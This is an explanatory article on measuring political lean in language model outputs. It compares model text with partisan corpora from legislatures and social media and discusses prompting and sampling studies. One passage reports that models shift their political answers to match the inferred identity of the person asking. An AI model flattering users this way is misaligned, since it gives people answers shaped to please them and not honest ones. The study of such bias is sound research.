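# Using partisan text from legislatures and social media to measure political lean in language model outputs

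## What political lean in text is and how a reference corpus measures it

Political lean is a systematic tendency of a text, or of a language model's outputs taken together, to resemble or favour one political side. Researchers can estimate it by comparing a model's writing with text whose political side they know, most often speeches by legislators. The comparison works because political opponents tend to use different words for the same thing, even when neither is stating an opinion.

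The United States taxes the property that a wealthy person leaves at death. The tax code uses the older term, "estate tax", while conservative opponents of the tax coined "death tax". In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro counted both terms in the record of the US Congress for 2005. Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. A sentence such as "the Senate will vote on the death tax on Thursday" takes no position on the tax, but the speaker is probably a Republican, since Republicans accounted for 365 of the 400 uses of "death tax". The difference was partly deliberate. A Republican staffer quoted in the paper described training members to say "death tax", reasoning that "estate tax" sounds like a burden on the rich and "death tax" like a burden on everybody.

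The Congressional Record serves here as a reference corpus, a body of text that researchers use as a standard of comparison because they know its authors' political side from outside the text. Members of Congress have party labels, so researchers don't have to judge for themselves which expressions sound conservative. They look for partisan phrases, which one side uses much more often than the other, and count them in text whose side they do not know. In 2005 the *Washington Post* printed "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the more conservative *Washington Times* printed it only 1.3 times as often. Gentzkow and Shapiro extended the comparison to 1,000 phrases and several hundred newspapers to build an index of slant, the economists' word for the political lean of news. Applying the same method to a chatbot's answers gives the chatbot a lean score, a number on a scale whose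 ends are two known sides.

Politics is easier to divide into two sides in the United States than in most other countries. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) use data that include speeches from nine parties in Portugal's parliament. They compare models with each party separately instead of placing them on one line.

### Content, framing and tone

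A text can lean politically through its content, framing or tone. Content is the topics, facts and people in the text, along with its stance, meaning whether it supports, opposes or is neutral towards a stated position. Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue to include and stress, such as cost, fairness or security. Tone is the feeling the text expresses towards people, parties or policies.

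An answer about the estate tax can lean politically in its content, framing or tone. An answer that recommends repeal leans in its content. One that recommends nothing but spends most of its length on families who must sell a farm to pay the tax, rather than on inherited fortunes, leans in its framing. One that gives a balanced account of the arguments but describes the senators on one side as principled and those on the other as cynical leans in its tone.

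In *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead treat framing as the broader term and divide it into content and style, with sentiment towards named people and groups under style. They had eleven open models write news headlines on contested topics and found that models which took the same position still stressed different details, a difference that a measure of stance alone would have missed.

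Lists of partisan phrases mix differences in topic with differences in framing. "Minimum wage" is on Gentzkow and Shapiro's list of Democratic phrases, probably because Democrats raised the subject more, since everyone uses that term. "Death tax" is on the Republican list because it was the Republicans' term for a subject that both parties discussed. The difference matters for chatbots because the user normally picks the topic. Any model asked about the minimum wage will write "minimum wage", so the phrase then reflects the question rather than the model's lean. An analysis of the reference corpus is somewhat reassuring. In *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) sorted congressional phrases into 22 topics and found that the parties' language had grown apart since the early 1990s mainly through different wording within a topic, and less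 through different choices of topic.

### From one answer to the lean of a model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text of *L* tokens is the product of the steps:

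*P*(text) = *P*(t₁) × *P*(t₂ | t₁) × … × *P*(t_L | t₁, …, t_L−1)

After the words "Congress voted to repeal the", a model might give "estate" a 6% probability and "death" 2%. Over many runs of the same prompt, both words will appear.

Developers train chat models in two stages, and political lean can enter at either. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text, mostly from web documents, and follows instructions poorly. The second trains that model to answer users, first on example answers and often also on people's or other models' judgements of its answers. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, found that both base and chat models use wording closer to congressional Democrats' than to Republicans', though the difference was much smaller for base models. Rozado cautions that base models often write incoherently, which would make a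 real lean look smaller than it is.

A model can give many different answers to the same prompt, so the lean of one answer is poor evidence of the model's lean. Even politicians are hard to place from a short sample. Gentzkow and colleagues estimate that an observer who heard one minute of a speech from the Congress of 2007–2009, about 33 usable phrases, would guess the speaker's party correctly 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the Congress of 1873–1875, the figure is 54%. A chatbot isn't subject to party discipline, so a paragraph from one probably carries less information about its lean than a minute of speech does about a senator's.

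Suppose 55% of a model's answers sound more Democratic than Republican. In a sample of 20 independent answers, chance alone typically moves that share by about 11 percentage points in either direction, enough to hide or reverse the lean. In a sample of 2,000, it moves the share by about one point. A larger sample does not reduce an error that all the answers share, such as one caused by a prompt that pulls them all the same way. An average can also hide differences between topics. Bang and colleagues found models that were more liberal on reproductive rights and more conservative on immigration, which would partly cancel out in a single score.

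A lean score measures how closely a text resembles a party's language. That resemblance is evidence of lean, but it does not prove that anyone holds a belief or intends anything. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that the politics of a newspaper's potential readers explained roughly 20% of the variation in slant, while the identity of its owner explained about 4%, too little to distinguish from zero. Often a paper sounded Republican because its town was Republican. The causes are even harder to trace in a language model. Its partisan phrasing may come from the mix of text in the training data or from the preferences of the people who rated its answers, and Rozado points out that neither requires a developer to have intended it. A model that writes "estate tax" may also just be using the legal name.

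### Why researchers looked beyond questionnaires

The more obvious method is to give the model a political test made for people. The most popular has been the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that places whoever takes it on an economic and a social axis. It has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. But few people use a chatbot this way. They ask for an explanation or a draft, and the model can present both sides or decline to choose.

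Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showed how much the format could matter. They put the 62 statements to GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, first as multiple choice and then as requests for free text, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in multiple choice and mostly disagreed in free text. No statement changed in the opposite direction. This suggests that the format itself was pushing the answers, either towards agreement in multiple choice or towards disagreement in free text.

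Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still have the problem. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models in April 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the 500 survey questions that most divide American partisans, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70–77% of the time. When the researchers put "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" before each question, the share fell to 14–43%. With "progressive Democrat" instead, it rose to 85–93%.

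Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual score partly reflects models adapting their answers to whoever seems to be asking, by default an academic who expects a left-leaning answer. When asked which option the asker wanted to hear, with no identity given, the models named the Democratic one 75% of the time. Another possible explanation is that a model treats the added sentence about the asker's identity as an instruction to answer like a conservative, which the two researchers accept is probably partly true. A score that starts at 77% also has less room to rise than to fall. Neither point removes the default lean, which barely changed when the asker claimed to be a university researcher. But the score varies with what the prompt says about the asker, so it isn't a fixed property of the model.

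The wording of a prompt can also change the political lean of a free-text answer. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models pairs of questions on contested topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. The two questions in a pair differed only in a loaded term, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". The swap reversed the side that the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed ones. Prompts affected both multiple-choice and free-text answers, and slanted premises had an especially strong effect on free-text ones. Using a term like "death tax" in a prompt may therefore tilt the answer whose lean is being measured.

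*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Political Compass Test because it makes large comparisons manageable and because earlier work found that models lean in the same direction on different tests, though it limits its conclusions to positions on that test. This use is reasonable, but correcting a questionnaire score to predict what a model will write is not, because nobody knows which way to correct it. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one study in which forced choice weakened the measured differences, another in which removing it strengthened them, and a third that found little change. Questionnaires may not work at all for base models. Lerner and Yvon cite work by Labat and colleagues in which base models' answers varied too much with the phrasing to support any conclusion.

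The argument for comparing text is fairly modest. This method examines the kind of output that people read, and it can detect framing and tone, which multiple-choice questionnaire answers cannot show. Its results depend on the prompt as much as a questionnaire's do, and the advice from Röttger and colleagues to make local claims, about a given use and set of prompts, applies equally.

### The steps of a measurement

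Studies that compare a model's writing with a reference corpus differ in technique but go through much the same steps.

1. Researchers collect text and label it with each author's party or voting record. Some of what separates the parties in a legislature has nothing to do with ideology: "yield the remainder of my time" is a phrase of whichever party holds the majority.
2. They prompt the model for many pieces of writing on political subjects, such as policy recommendations. A loaded word or an implied asker in the prompt can shift all the answers together.
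3. They extract markers, the features that tell the two sides apart, by counting phrases or by training a classifier. Many rare phrases belong to one party by pure chance, and Gentzkow and colleagues show that this false signal can be far larger than the true one.
4. They combine the markers into a score. One frequent phrase can swamp the rest, as happened with the *Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper that Gentzkow and Shapiro had to drop because "African American" supplied a large share of its matches and its score lay more than 13 standard deviations from the average.
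5. They validate the score against texts that someone else has already judged. Rozado's score correlated at 0.80 with outside ratings of 48 news outlets, but a measure that sorts newspapers well may still sort chatbot answers badly.
6. They choose a neutral point, the value of the score that they take to mean no lean. The midpoint between two parties is easy to compute, and scholars disagree about whether it is neutral.

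## Building the reference corpus from legislatures and social media

Legislators use different language in the chamber, in election programmes and on Twitter, so researchers who compare a chatbot with a party have to choose which of the party's texts to use. The choice affects the score, and a score built on one kind of text is often less accurate when applied to another.

### The main sources

The longest series of party-labelled text comes from the Congressional Record, the nearly verbatim account of what members say on the floor of the US Congress. Gentzkow and colleagues wrote a program that split scanned volumes for 1873 to 2016 into speeches and matched each speech to a member. After cleaning, their data hold 287 million uses of 508,352 different bigrams (pairs of consecutive words) by 7,732 speakers. In *Supplement to Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, Gentzkow,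 Shapiro and Taddy (2019) checked a sample by hand and found that the program had correctly located the start of 94% of speeches in the bound volumes and 99.7% in the daily edition. Members may correct and extend their remarks before printing, so the Record is partly a written document. For sessions after 2016, researchers have to process the Record themselves. The Sunlight Foundation's *Sample the new, à la carte, Congressional Record parser* (2014) describes a program that downloads and splits it for any range of dates.

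The closest European equivalent is ParlaMint, a set of parliamentary corpora in one common format. Version 5.0, which Erjavec, Kopp and colleagues released in July 2025, has 1.23 billion words from 29 countries and autonomous regions, with 9 to 126 million words for each. Besides party, its labels show whether the speaker's party was in government or opposition, whether the speaker was a minister, and the party's left-right position according to Wikipedia and expert ratings. In *Parliamentary ParlaCAP Dataset and CAP Topic Classifier*, Kuzman Pungeršek (2025) announced a simpler version in table form, with the topic and sentiment of about 8 million speeches from 28 parliaments.

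Speeches from European Parliament debates are available in many languages. Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, built a corpus called 21-EuroParl from an archive of 191,921 speeches. Many of the archive's supposed translations were copies of the original, and only 37,799 speeches were actually available in all 21 languages. After matching the translations sentence by sentence, they kept 72,234 sentences in each language, about 40 million words in total, from 1,094 speakers and 272 national parties.

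With this design, if a model treats a party differently in Polish and in Spanish, the reason cannot be that the party said different things. But most of the text in any one language is translated, and a translator may not preserve a choice like "death tax" over "estate tax". The corpus records the original language, so researchers can leave the translations out. Machine translation adds another risk. The language models that Lerner and Yvon tested translated text from the large parties of left and right better than text from outsider parties. ParlaMint also comes in a machine-translated English version, which will represent outsider parties less faithfully if its translation system has the same weakness.

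Election programmes are the most deliberate statements that parties make. The Manifesto Project has classified the contents of programmes that more than 1,000 parties in over 50 countries have issued since 1945. *Manifesto Project Main Dataset (Party Preferences)* (Volkens, Krause et al., 2019) lists 4,456 programmes from 738 elections, or about six per election. The coverage is wide, but there is little text per party because a party normally writes one programme every few years.

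The simplest social media source is PoliticalTweets, a set of 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used it to study how a language model represents partisanship. Some larger collections contain no text. Documenting the Now (2020) lists 2.8 million tweets by members of the 2019–2021 Congress only by identification number, so researchers have to fetch the text from the platform and cannot recover deleted tweets. Another source is news articles that politicians share, which researchers have used mainly to train classifiers.

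*Measuring Partisanship and Representation in Online Congressional Communications* (Kistner, Heseltine and colleagues, 2025), a working paper of the Center for Effective Lawmaking, has the largest American collection of online messages. It reports about 4.7 million tweets, 2.4 million Facebook posts and 184,000 email newsletters from 1,034 members of Congress, although the newsletters in the paper's table add up to only about 160,000. The team started downloading posts in 2018, so anything that members deleted before then is missing.

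| Corpus | Years | Languages | Labels | Access | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Congressional Record | 1873–2016 | English | Party, state, chamber, gender | Public download | Gentzkow and colleagues |
| ParlaMint 5.0 | Mostly 2015 to mid-2022 | 29 | Party, government or opposition, left–right position, topic | Public download, open licence | Erjavec and colleagues |
| 21-EuroParl | 2009–2011 | 21 | National party, European party, committee, country | Public download | Lerner and Yvon |
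| Manifesto Project | 1945 to the present | Those of over 50 countries | Party, policy category | Online database | Manifesto Project |
| PoliticalTweets | September 2016 to February 2023 | English | Party | Public download | Tam |
| Center for Effective Lawmaking | 2009–2022 | English | Party, purpose of message, partisanship score | Intended as a public dataset | Kistner and colleagues |

### Labels from party and from votes

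Party membership is the simplest label, though members sometimes change party. When a member switches, Gentzkow and colleagues assign all of that member's speech from the term to the new party. This does little harm in Congress, where switching is rare. The same rule would work badly for the German parliament of 2021–2025, where a group of members left Die Linke to form the Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht. *GermaParl v2.3.0-rc1* (Leonhardt and Blaette, 2025) therefore labels those members by their party on the date of each debate.

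A party label treats a centrist and a radical in the same party as identical. A position computed from votes can separate them. The best-known example is the DW-NOMINATE score, which the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed to place members of Congress on a line from liberal to conservative. The idea works even with three legislators and three votes:

| | Raise the minimum wage | Fund new railways | Cut income tax |
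|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | No | No | Yes |

1. Assume that each legislator has a position on a line, and that each vote has a cutting point. Legislators on one side of the point tend to vote yes and those on the other side tend to vote no.
2. Try the order Ana, Ben, Carla. A cut between Ana and Ben explains the minimum wage vote, and a cut between Ben and Carla explains the other two. All nine individual votes fit.
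3. Try the other orders. With Ana in the middle, no single cut can separate her from both colleagues on the minimum wage, so at least one vote doesn't fit. With Carla in the middle, at least two don't.
4. Compare the probabilities. If legislators vote as the line predicts 90% of the time, the first order gives the recorded votes a probability of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. With Ana in the middle the figure is 0.9⁸ × 0.1, about 0.04, and with Carla in the middle it is about 0.005. The first order wins.
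5. Choose a direction. The votes alone do not show which end is liberal, so researchers settle that by convention.

The real method replaces the flat 90% with a probability that depends on distance. A legislator at the cutting point is equally likely to vote either way, while one far from it is more predictable. A computer then adjusts all the positions and cutting points together until the recorded votes are as probable as possible, which gives the distances between legislators as well as their order. "DW" stands for "dynamic, weighted." The method is dynamic because a member's position may drift over a career, and weighted because a second line, with its own weight, captures issues that divide the parties internally. Scores on the main line run from about −1 for the most liberal members to +1 for the most conservative.

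The method assumes that members who vote together hold similar views. Suppose a fourth vote concerns a modest climate bill, which Ana rejects as too weak and Carla rejects as too strong. Because both vote "no", the method places Ana closer to Carla. Kistner and colleagues point out that DW-NOMINATE ranks Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and five allies between 282nd and 379th most liberal of 447 House Democrats, though they are widely regarded as among the most left-wing Democrats in Congress. The usual explanation is that they cast votes like Ana's. By the wording of their online messages, they rank between 15th and 170th.

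Votes are a poorer guide to political lean in parliaments where members nearly always follow the party line, because they then mostly separate government from opposition. Expert ratings, such as those in ParlaMint, work better there. Legislators can also be labeled by how their constituents vote. The version of the 2005 congressional data described in RDocumentation's *congress109* gives each speaker's party, vote-based scores, and the Republican share of the vote in the speaker's constituency. Labeled by that share, a Republican from a mostly Democratic state counts as fairly Democratic.

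The choice between labeling text by a member's party and by the member's votes matters less than it might seem, because wording predicts votes mostly by indicating party. Across all sessions since 1873, Gentzkow and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between how Republican a member's language was and how conservatively the member voted, but only 0.13 after they controlled for party. Kistner and colleagues, using more recent text, found a correlation of 0.91 across both parties and no more than 0.49 within either. A lean score built from such text should therefore be much better at telling a Democrat from a Republican than at telling a moderate Democrat from a left-wing one.

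### Labelling ordinary users

Politicians are few and write in an unusual way. Ordinary people provide far more text, but few have a public party label, so researchers infer one from their behaviour.

Pablo Barberá's *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together* (2015) uses the accounts that people follow on Twitter. It assumes that users prefer to follow politicians whose views resemble their own:

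*P*(user *i* follows politician *j*) = logit⁻¹(αⱼ + βᵢ − γ(θᵢ − φⱼ)²)

Here θᵢ is the user's position and φⱼ the politician's, αⱼ measures the politician's popularity, βᵢ measures the user's interest in politics, and γ sets how much the distance between the two positions matters. The function logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability. If α + β is 0 and γ is 1, a user at −1 has a 50% probability of following a politician at −1 and about a 2% probability of following one at +1. The method finds the positions that make the observed follows most probable. The terms for popularity and interest keep it from treating everybody who follows a president as a supporter.

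The assumption that users follow politicians they agree with is wrong for some people. Journalists follow both sides for work, and some users follow opponents to argue with them. The estimated position is also very uncertain for someone who follows only one or two politicians. Each post takes the label of its account, so a conservative's thoughts on football enter the corpus as conservative text.

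A simpler approach is to label people by where they post, for example by treating everything in a conservative Reddit group as conservative. But such groups also attract visitors who come to disagree. Their regular members are more engaged than most voters and develop their own jokes and jargon, which a classifier can mistake for ideology.

Random labelling mistakes make the two sides look more alike than they are. Suppose conservatives use a phrase 90 times per million words and liberals use it 10 times. If a fifth of the text on each side is mislabelled, the apparent rates become 74 and 26, and a ratio of nine to one shrinks to less than three to one. Mistakes that all go in one direction are worse, because they can shift the whole scale.

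### How the source colours the language

Parliamentary speech is full of procedural phrases, whose use depends on which party holds the majority. To filter them out, Gentzkow and colleagues listed every bigram in two manuals, *Robert's Rules of Order* and a glossary of Senate procedure. They then looked for other phrases that often appeared in speeches where at least 30% of the bigrams came from the manuals. Some procedural phrases remained, such as "demand a second" and "reserve objection", which were associated with Republicans in 1987–1988, when they were the minority in both chambers. A chatbot is unlikely to write either phrase, so leftovers like these have a limited effect on its score.

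Being in government also affects a party's language, and this effect is harder to remove. Ministers defend programmes and announce results, while opposition members criticise and demand explanations. A chatbot that describes public services in a calm, constructive way might sound like a minister of whichever party holds office. A measure based on British debates would then have placed the same chatbot closer to the Conservatives in 2023 and closer to Labour in 2025. Researchers can check for this using ParlaMint's government and opposition labels. In the United States, they can correct for it by using text from periods when each party held the majority, but many studies do not. Kistner and colleagues reviewed 30 articles on Congress members' online messages and found that 17 used two years of data or less, the length of a single Congress.

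Election programmes contain almost no procedural language, but each party describes its own plans favourably and picks the subjects on which it expects to win. This makes it even harder to separate topic from wording.

Hashtags in social media posts, such as "#BidenBudget" and "#MakeRentAffordable", identify a side well, but a chatbot rarely uses hashtags unless a user asks for a post. Many messages also have no political content. Kistner and colleagues sorted messages into six types, including credit claiming, position taking and attacks on the other party, and 29% of tweets fitted none of them. When Tam asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, to name the party behind a single tweet, it was right 64.4% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for guessing. Tam attributes part of the shortfall to tweets such as Senator Rand Paul's annual "Happy Festivus". Newsletters are longer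 and go mainly to constituents, so they contain more local business.

Politicians also write differently from their voters. "Outer continental shelf" was a strongly Republican phrase in 2007–2008, during a dispute over offshore drilling, but few Republican voters would use it in conversation. Text by ordinary users avoids this problem, but its partisan labels are less reliable. Legislators' speech is probably the better starting point for most chatbot studies, because a chatbot's explanations of policy resemble it more than they resemble arguments on Reddit.

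### Cleaning the text

Raw text contains many differences that have nothing to do with politics. Gentzkow and colleagues delete hyphens and apostrophes, turn other punctuation into spaces, drop very common words and reduce the remaining words to their stems. Take the sentence "Congress should repeal the death tax on family-owned farms." After cleaning, it becomes:

congress · repeal · death · tax · familyown · farm

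The program then counts five bigrams, from "congress repeal" to "familyown farm". "Death tax" is unchanged, but "tax familyown" joins words that the speaker separated with "on", which has been removed.

A second round of cleaning removes phrases that identify speakers without showing their politics. Gentzkow and colleagues drop members' surnames and the names of states, since a party that holds most of the seats in Texas will say "Texas" more often. They also drop numbers and months. They keep only phrases that occur at least 100 times overall, at least 10 times in one Congress, and are used by at least 10 speakers, counting a member once for each Congress. These thresholds remove many phrases that are common only because one member happens to favour them. Tweets need extra steps for links, account names and hashtags. Researchers have to apply the same steps to the chatbot's answers, because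 otherwise "family-owned" in an answer will not match "familyown" in the corpus.

Parties also differ in how much they say and in how long their texts are. Differences in length can distort a comparison because language models predict longer passages more accurately per character. In their study of Portuguese and other parties, Lerner and Yvon sampled texts so that every party had a similar mix of lengths. They excluded parties with fewer than 100 texts, and dropped several languages that then had fewer than two parties left. In countries with many parties, balancing the corpus can exclude the small ones.

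### Choosing the years

The party that uses a phrase more can change over time. "Minimum wage" was on the Democratic list for 2005, but in 1987–1988 it was among the ten most Republican phrases in Congress. "Tax relief" also switched between the parties before becoming consistently associated with one. Under a list from 1988, a chatbot's mention of the minimum wage would count as evidence of a Republican lean. Pooling both periods might make the phrase look neutral, even though it was partisan in each.

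Other phrases go out of use. The most Republican phrase of 1987–1988 was "Judge Bork", after Ronald Reagan's failed nominee to the Supreme Court. "Job creator" was partisan only while Congress was debating the subject. Phrases like these seldom appear in a chatbot's answers, so an outdated list produces fewer matches and a noisier score.

A short, recent window avoids these problems but contains less text and makes it harder to separate party from majority status. Kistner and colleagues compromise by collecting 14 years of messages and estimating the partisanship of words separately for each Congress. Researchers can then see which phrases keep their partisan lean when the majority changes, and give those more weight.

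### AI-written text in the record

Another problem is that chatbots may have written some of the text produced since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) looked for such text in written statements to the British parliament and in motions (members' written proposals) in the Swedish parliament. They took 1,400 texts per country from 2014 to 2020, had language models write new versions from summaries, and trained a classifier to tell the human and machine versions apart. They then ran the classifier on all the statements and motions from 2021 to April 2026.

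| | First period | Latest period |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, whole text flagged | 0.1% (2021) | 2.1% (2026) |
| Britain, at least one paragraph flagged | 2.4% (2021) | 15.5% (2026) |
| Sweden, whole text flagged | 0.03% (2021–22) | 6.5% (2025–26) |
| Sweden, at least one paragraph flagged | 1.0% (2021–22) | 9.4% (2025–26) |

The first period came before ChatGPT, so its figures show how often the classifier flags human writing by mistake. Subtracting them leaves about 13% of British statements and 8% of Swedish motions with at least one paragraph that a model probably wrote or heavily edited. None of the texts disclosed the use of a model. The estimate assumes that the rate of false alarms hasn't changed, but human writing changes, and some politicians may have picked up phrases from reading chatbot output. The classifier may also miss text from some models, because it was trained on only two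 in English and one in Swedish. The study left out transcribed speeches, which make up most reference corpora, so its rates don't show how often members read out speeches that a chatbot drafted.

Even a small share of AI text could distort a lean score if one party uses chatbots more than the other. Suppose chatbots produce a stock phrase once per 1,000 words and legislators never use it unaided. If chatbots write 10% of one party's text and 2% of the other's, the phrase will be five times as common in the first party's text. A program that looks for partisan phrases will assign it to that party, and every chatbot will then appear to lean that way, whatever its politics. If both parties use chatbots equally, the distortion is milder. Their language becomes more alike, so the scale separates them less well.

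It is safest to build the standard from text written before late 2022. Most of the large collections end around then, although PoliticalTweets runs a few months longer and the German corpus continues to March 2025. This standard will miss partisan phrases coined since then. Researchers who need current vocabulary can build one list of phrases from the older text and another from the newer text, then check whether a chatbot's score depends on phrases that appear only in the newer list.

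## Prompting the model and sampling text to score

Researchers compare the reference corpus with text from the model, and much of that text depends on the prompt. In October 2026, the design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them, "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). A week later, a Princeton University team had ChatGPT users ask for voting advice in their own accounts, without the instruction to choose. The team's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), published by the Algorithms+Elections Project, reports that only 2 of 576 answers recommended a candidate outright.

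OpenAI objected that Convovo's test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The interface may explain part of the difference, but the instruction to choose probably explains more. A forced choice, like a multiple-choice questionnaire, is poor evidence of what voters normally read.

### What each kind of task can reveal

| Task | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
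|---|---|---|
| Policy recommendations | Which measures the model proposes and what it calls them | Little about tone, since few answers discuss politicians |
| News headlines | Framing and tone, because a headline has room for only one angle | Too short to contain many partisan phrases |
| Essays and articles | Content and framing at length | Often present both sides in turn, which mixes their vocabularies |
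| Social media posts | Stance and tone | The format encourages slogans, whatever the model's lean |
| Advice to a voter | Preference between parties or candidates | Most answers avoid a choice unless the prompt forces one |

Policy recommendations, which Rozado used, suit a comparison with Congress because legislators also argue for measures. But any writing task tells us less about the model's own lean once the user asks for a particular side. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) gave GPT 5.4 mini requests for writing, information and opinions on six topics, and scored the answers from −2 to +2, with one side of the debate at each end. When the user favoured more open immigration, the written texts scored about 1.8 points towards that side, while answers to requests for information or opinions scored between 0.8 and 1.6. Chalkidis concludes that writing tasks mostly measure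 whether the model follows instructions.

### Prompts from real conversations

Researchers who invent their own prompts may test requests that nobody makes. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) started instead from 1.77 million opening messages in five collections of real chatbot conversations.

1. They removed messages that were not in English or were clearly about something else, such as programming, which left 408,100.
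2. GPT-4 picked out the 32,100 that had to do with politics.
3. A program grouped similar messages, and the researchers went through the groups by hand to extract 212 issues, from the legalisation of marijuana to the Yugoslav Wars.
4. GPT-4 found 8,700 messages that asked for help with writing. Four graduate students replaced the issue in each with a blank and deleted any words that took a side, but kept the spelling mistakes. A request for "a positive poeem about trump getting indicted" became a request for a "poeem" about any issue. This produced 3,916 different templates.
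5. The researchers wrote each issue in three versions, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad", and combined every version with every template to get 2.49 million prompts.

They tested ten models, most of them in November 2024, using 1,000 of the templates. They labelled each answer as for, hedged for, neutral, hedged against or against. On at least 70% of the issues, each model gave the same kind of answer to most of the neutral prompts. For 20 issues, they could also compare the models with American voters on a scale from −1 to +1. On average, the models were 0.27 away from Democratic voters and 0.77 away from Republican voters. The voters were self-selected visitors to a political website, and all ten models are now old.

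Each IssueBench template is realistic on its own, but pairing templates with issues often produces unrealistic requests. For example, one template asks for a spy film, and it counts as much as an essay template on every issue, including tax policy. An IssueBench score is therefore an average over a wide range of possible requests. To estimate what users receive, researchers would have to weight the tasks by how often people ask for them.

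### Neutral wording and mirrored prompts

A prompt can be slanted towards one side even if it contains no loaded terms. Chalkidis compared template prompts in the style of IssueBench with prompts that another model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote after seeing real examples. When the prompts were neutral requests for information about climate change, answers to the templates averaged −1.63, close to full support for urgent action, while answers to the model-written prompts averaged −0.39. The templates contained the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which seems to imply that a response is needed.

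Across all 18 neutral combinations of topic and task, answers to templates averaged 0.48 points from neutral, compared with 0.07 for the other prompts. Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85% of the gap, so templates may do little harm on other topics. The lower figure may also be off, because Claude had instructions to make its neutral prompts sound even-handed, and an even-handed question may invite a balanced answer from a model that would otherwise lean.

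Mirrored prompts avoid the need for perfectly neutral wording. Researchers write each request twice, once for each side, and keep the length, format and strength of the request the same. If *s*(A) is the average score when the prompt asks for side A, and *s*(B) the average when it asks for side B, then:

lean = (*s*(A) + *s*(B)) / 2

compliance = (*s*(B) − *s*(A)) / 2

A model that writes equally strongly for both sides has a lean of zero, however partisan the texts are. In Chalkidis's model-written prompts on immigration, writing requests scored −1.82 when they favoured openness and +0.85 when they favoured restriction. This gives a lean of about −0.5, towards openness, and a compliance of about 1.3. The neutral writing prompts on the same topic scored 0.00, so only the mirrored pair showed the difference. Safety training that discourages hostile text about migrants could also produce this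 difference, but readers would still get a stronger text for one side than for the other.

### The Swedish election study

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test in a multi-party country. Before the Swedish election of September 2026, the team prompted six models to write about 107 policy proposals, such as adopting the euro. They took 97 proposals from popular online quizzes that match voters with parties, which also list each party's position, and added ten of their own. They translated 77 IssueBench templates into Swedish, for texts including speeches, opinion pieces and Instagram captions. Combining each proposal with each template, in three versions, produced 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in total.

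Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each text as only for the proposal, mostly for, neutral, mostly against, only against, or a refusal. The first five labels count as +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2. On a proposal to introduce a third legal gender, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts only for, 1 mostly for, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against, and refused three times. Its position is the average, (22 + 1 − 17 − 40) / 74, or −0.46. The Liberals, at −1 on this proposal, are 0.54 away, and the Left Party, at +2, is 2.46 away. Averaging these distances over the 97 quiz proposals gives each model's distance from each party.

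The Social Democrats, the main centre-left party, were closest to all six models, at distances of 1.45 to 1.52. But the differences between parties were small, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the main centre-right party. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as evidence of moderation. That reading is generous, because the parties' positions are always ±1 or ±2. A model that scored 0 on everything would be closest to whichever party most often chose "agree" or "disagree" over the stronger options, whatever that party's politics. ChatGPT's model comes close to this, since most of its texts were neutral on 77 of the 107 proposals.

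The wording of the prompts also pushed the models towards agreement. For example, the "neutral" version of the euro prompt asked for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. No model wrote mostly against any proposal when given the neutral prompts, and Bruinsma and colleagues warn that the choice and wording of the proposals may explain this.

This complicates the comparison between Grok and the other models. Grok's texts were much more supportive of deporting dual citizens (+1.55, against an average of +0.68 for the other five models) and of sending children to prison (+1.40 against +0.63). But Grok also produced more one-sided support in general. On 50 of the 107 proposals, most of its texts mentioned only arguments in favour, compared with 38 for DeepSeek, the next most one-sided model.

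Two proposals on gender work almost like a mirrored pair:

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |

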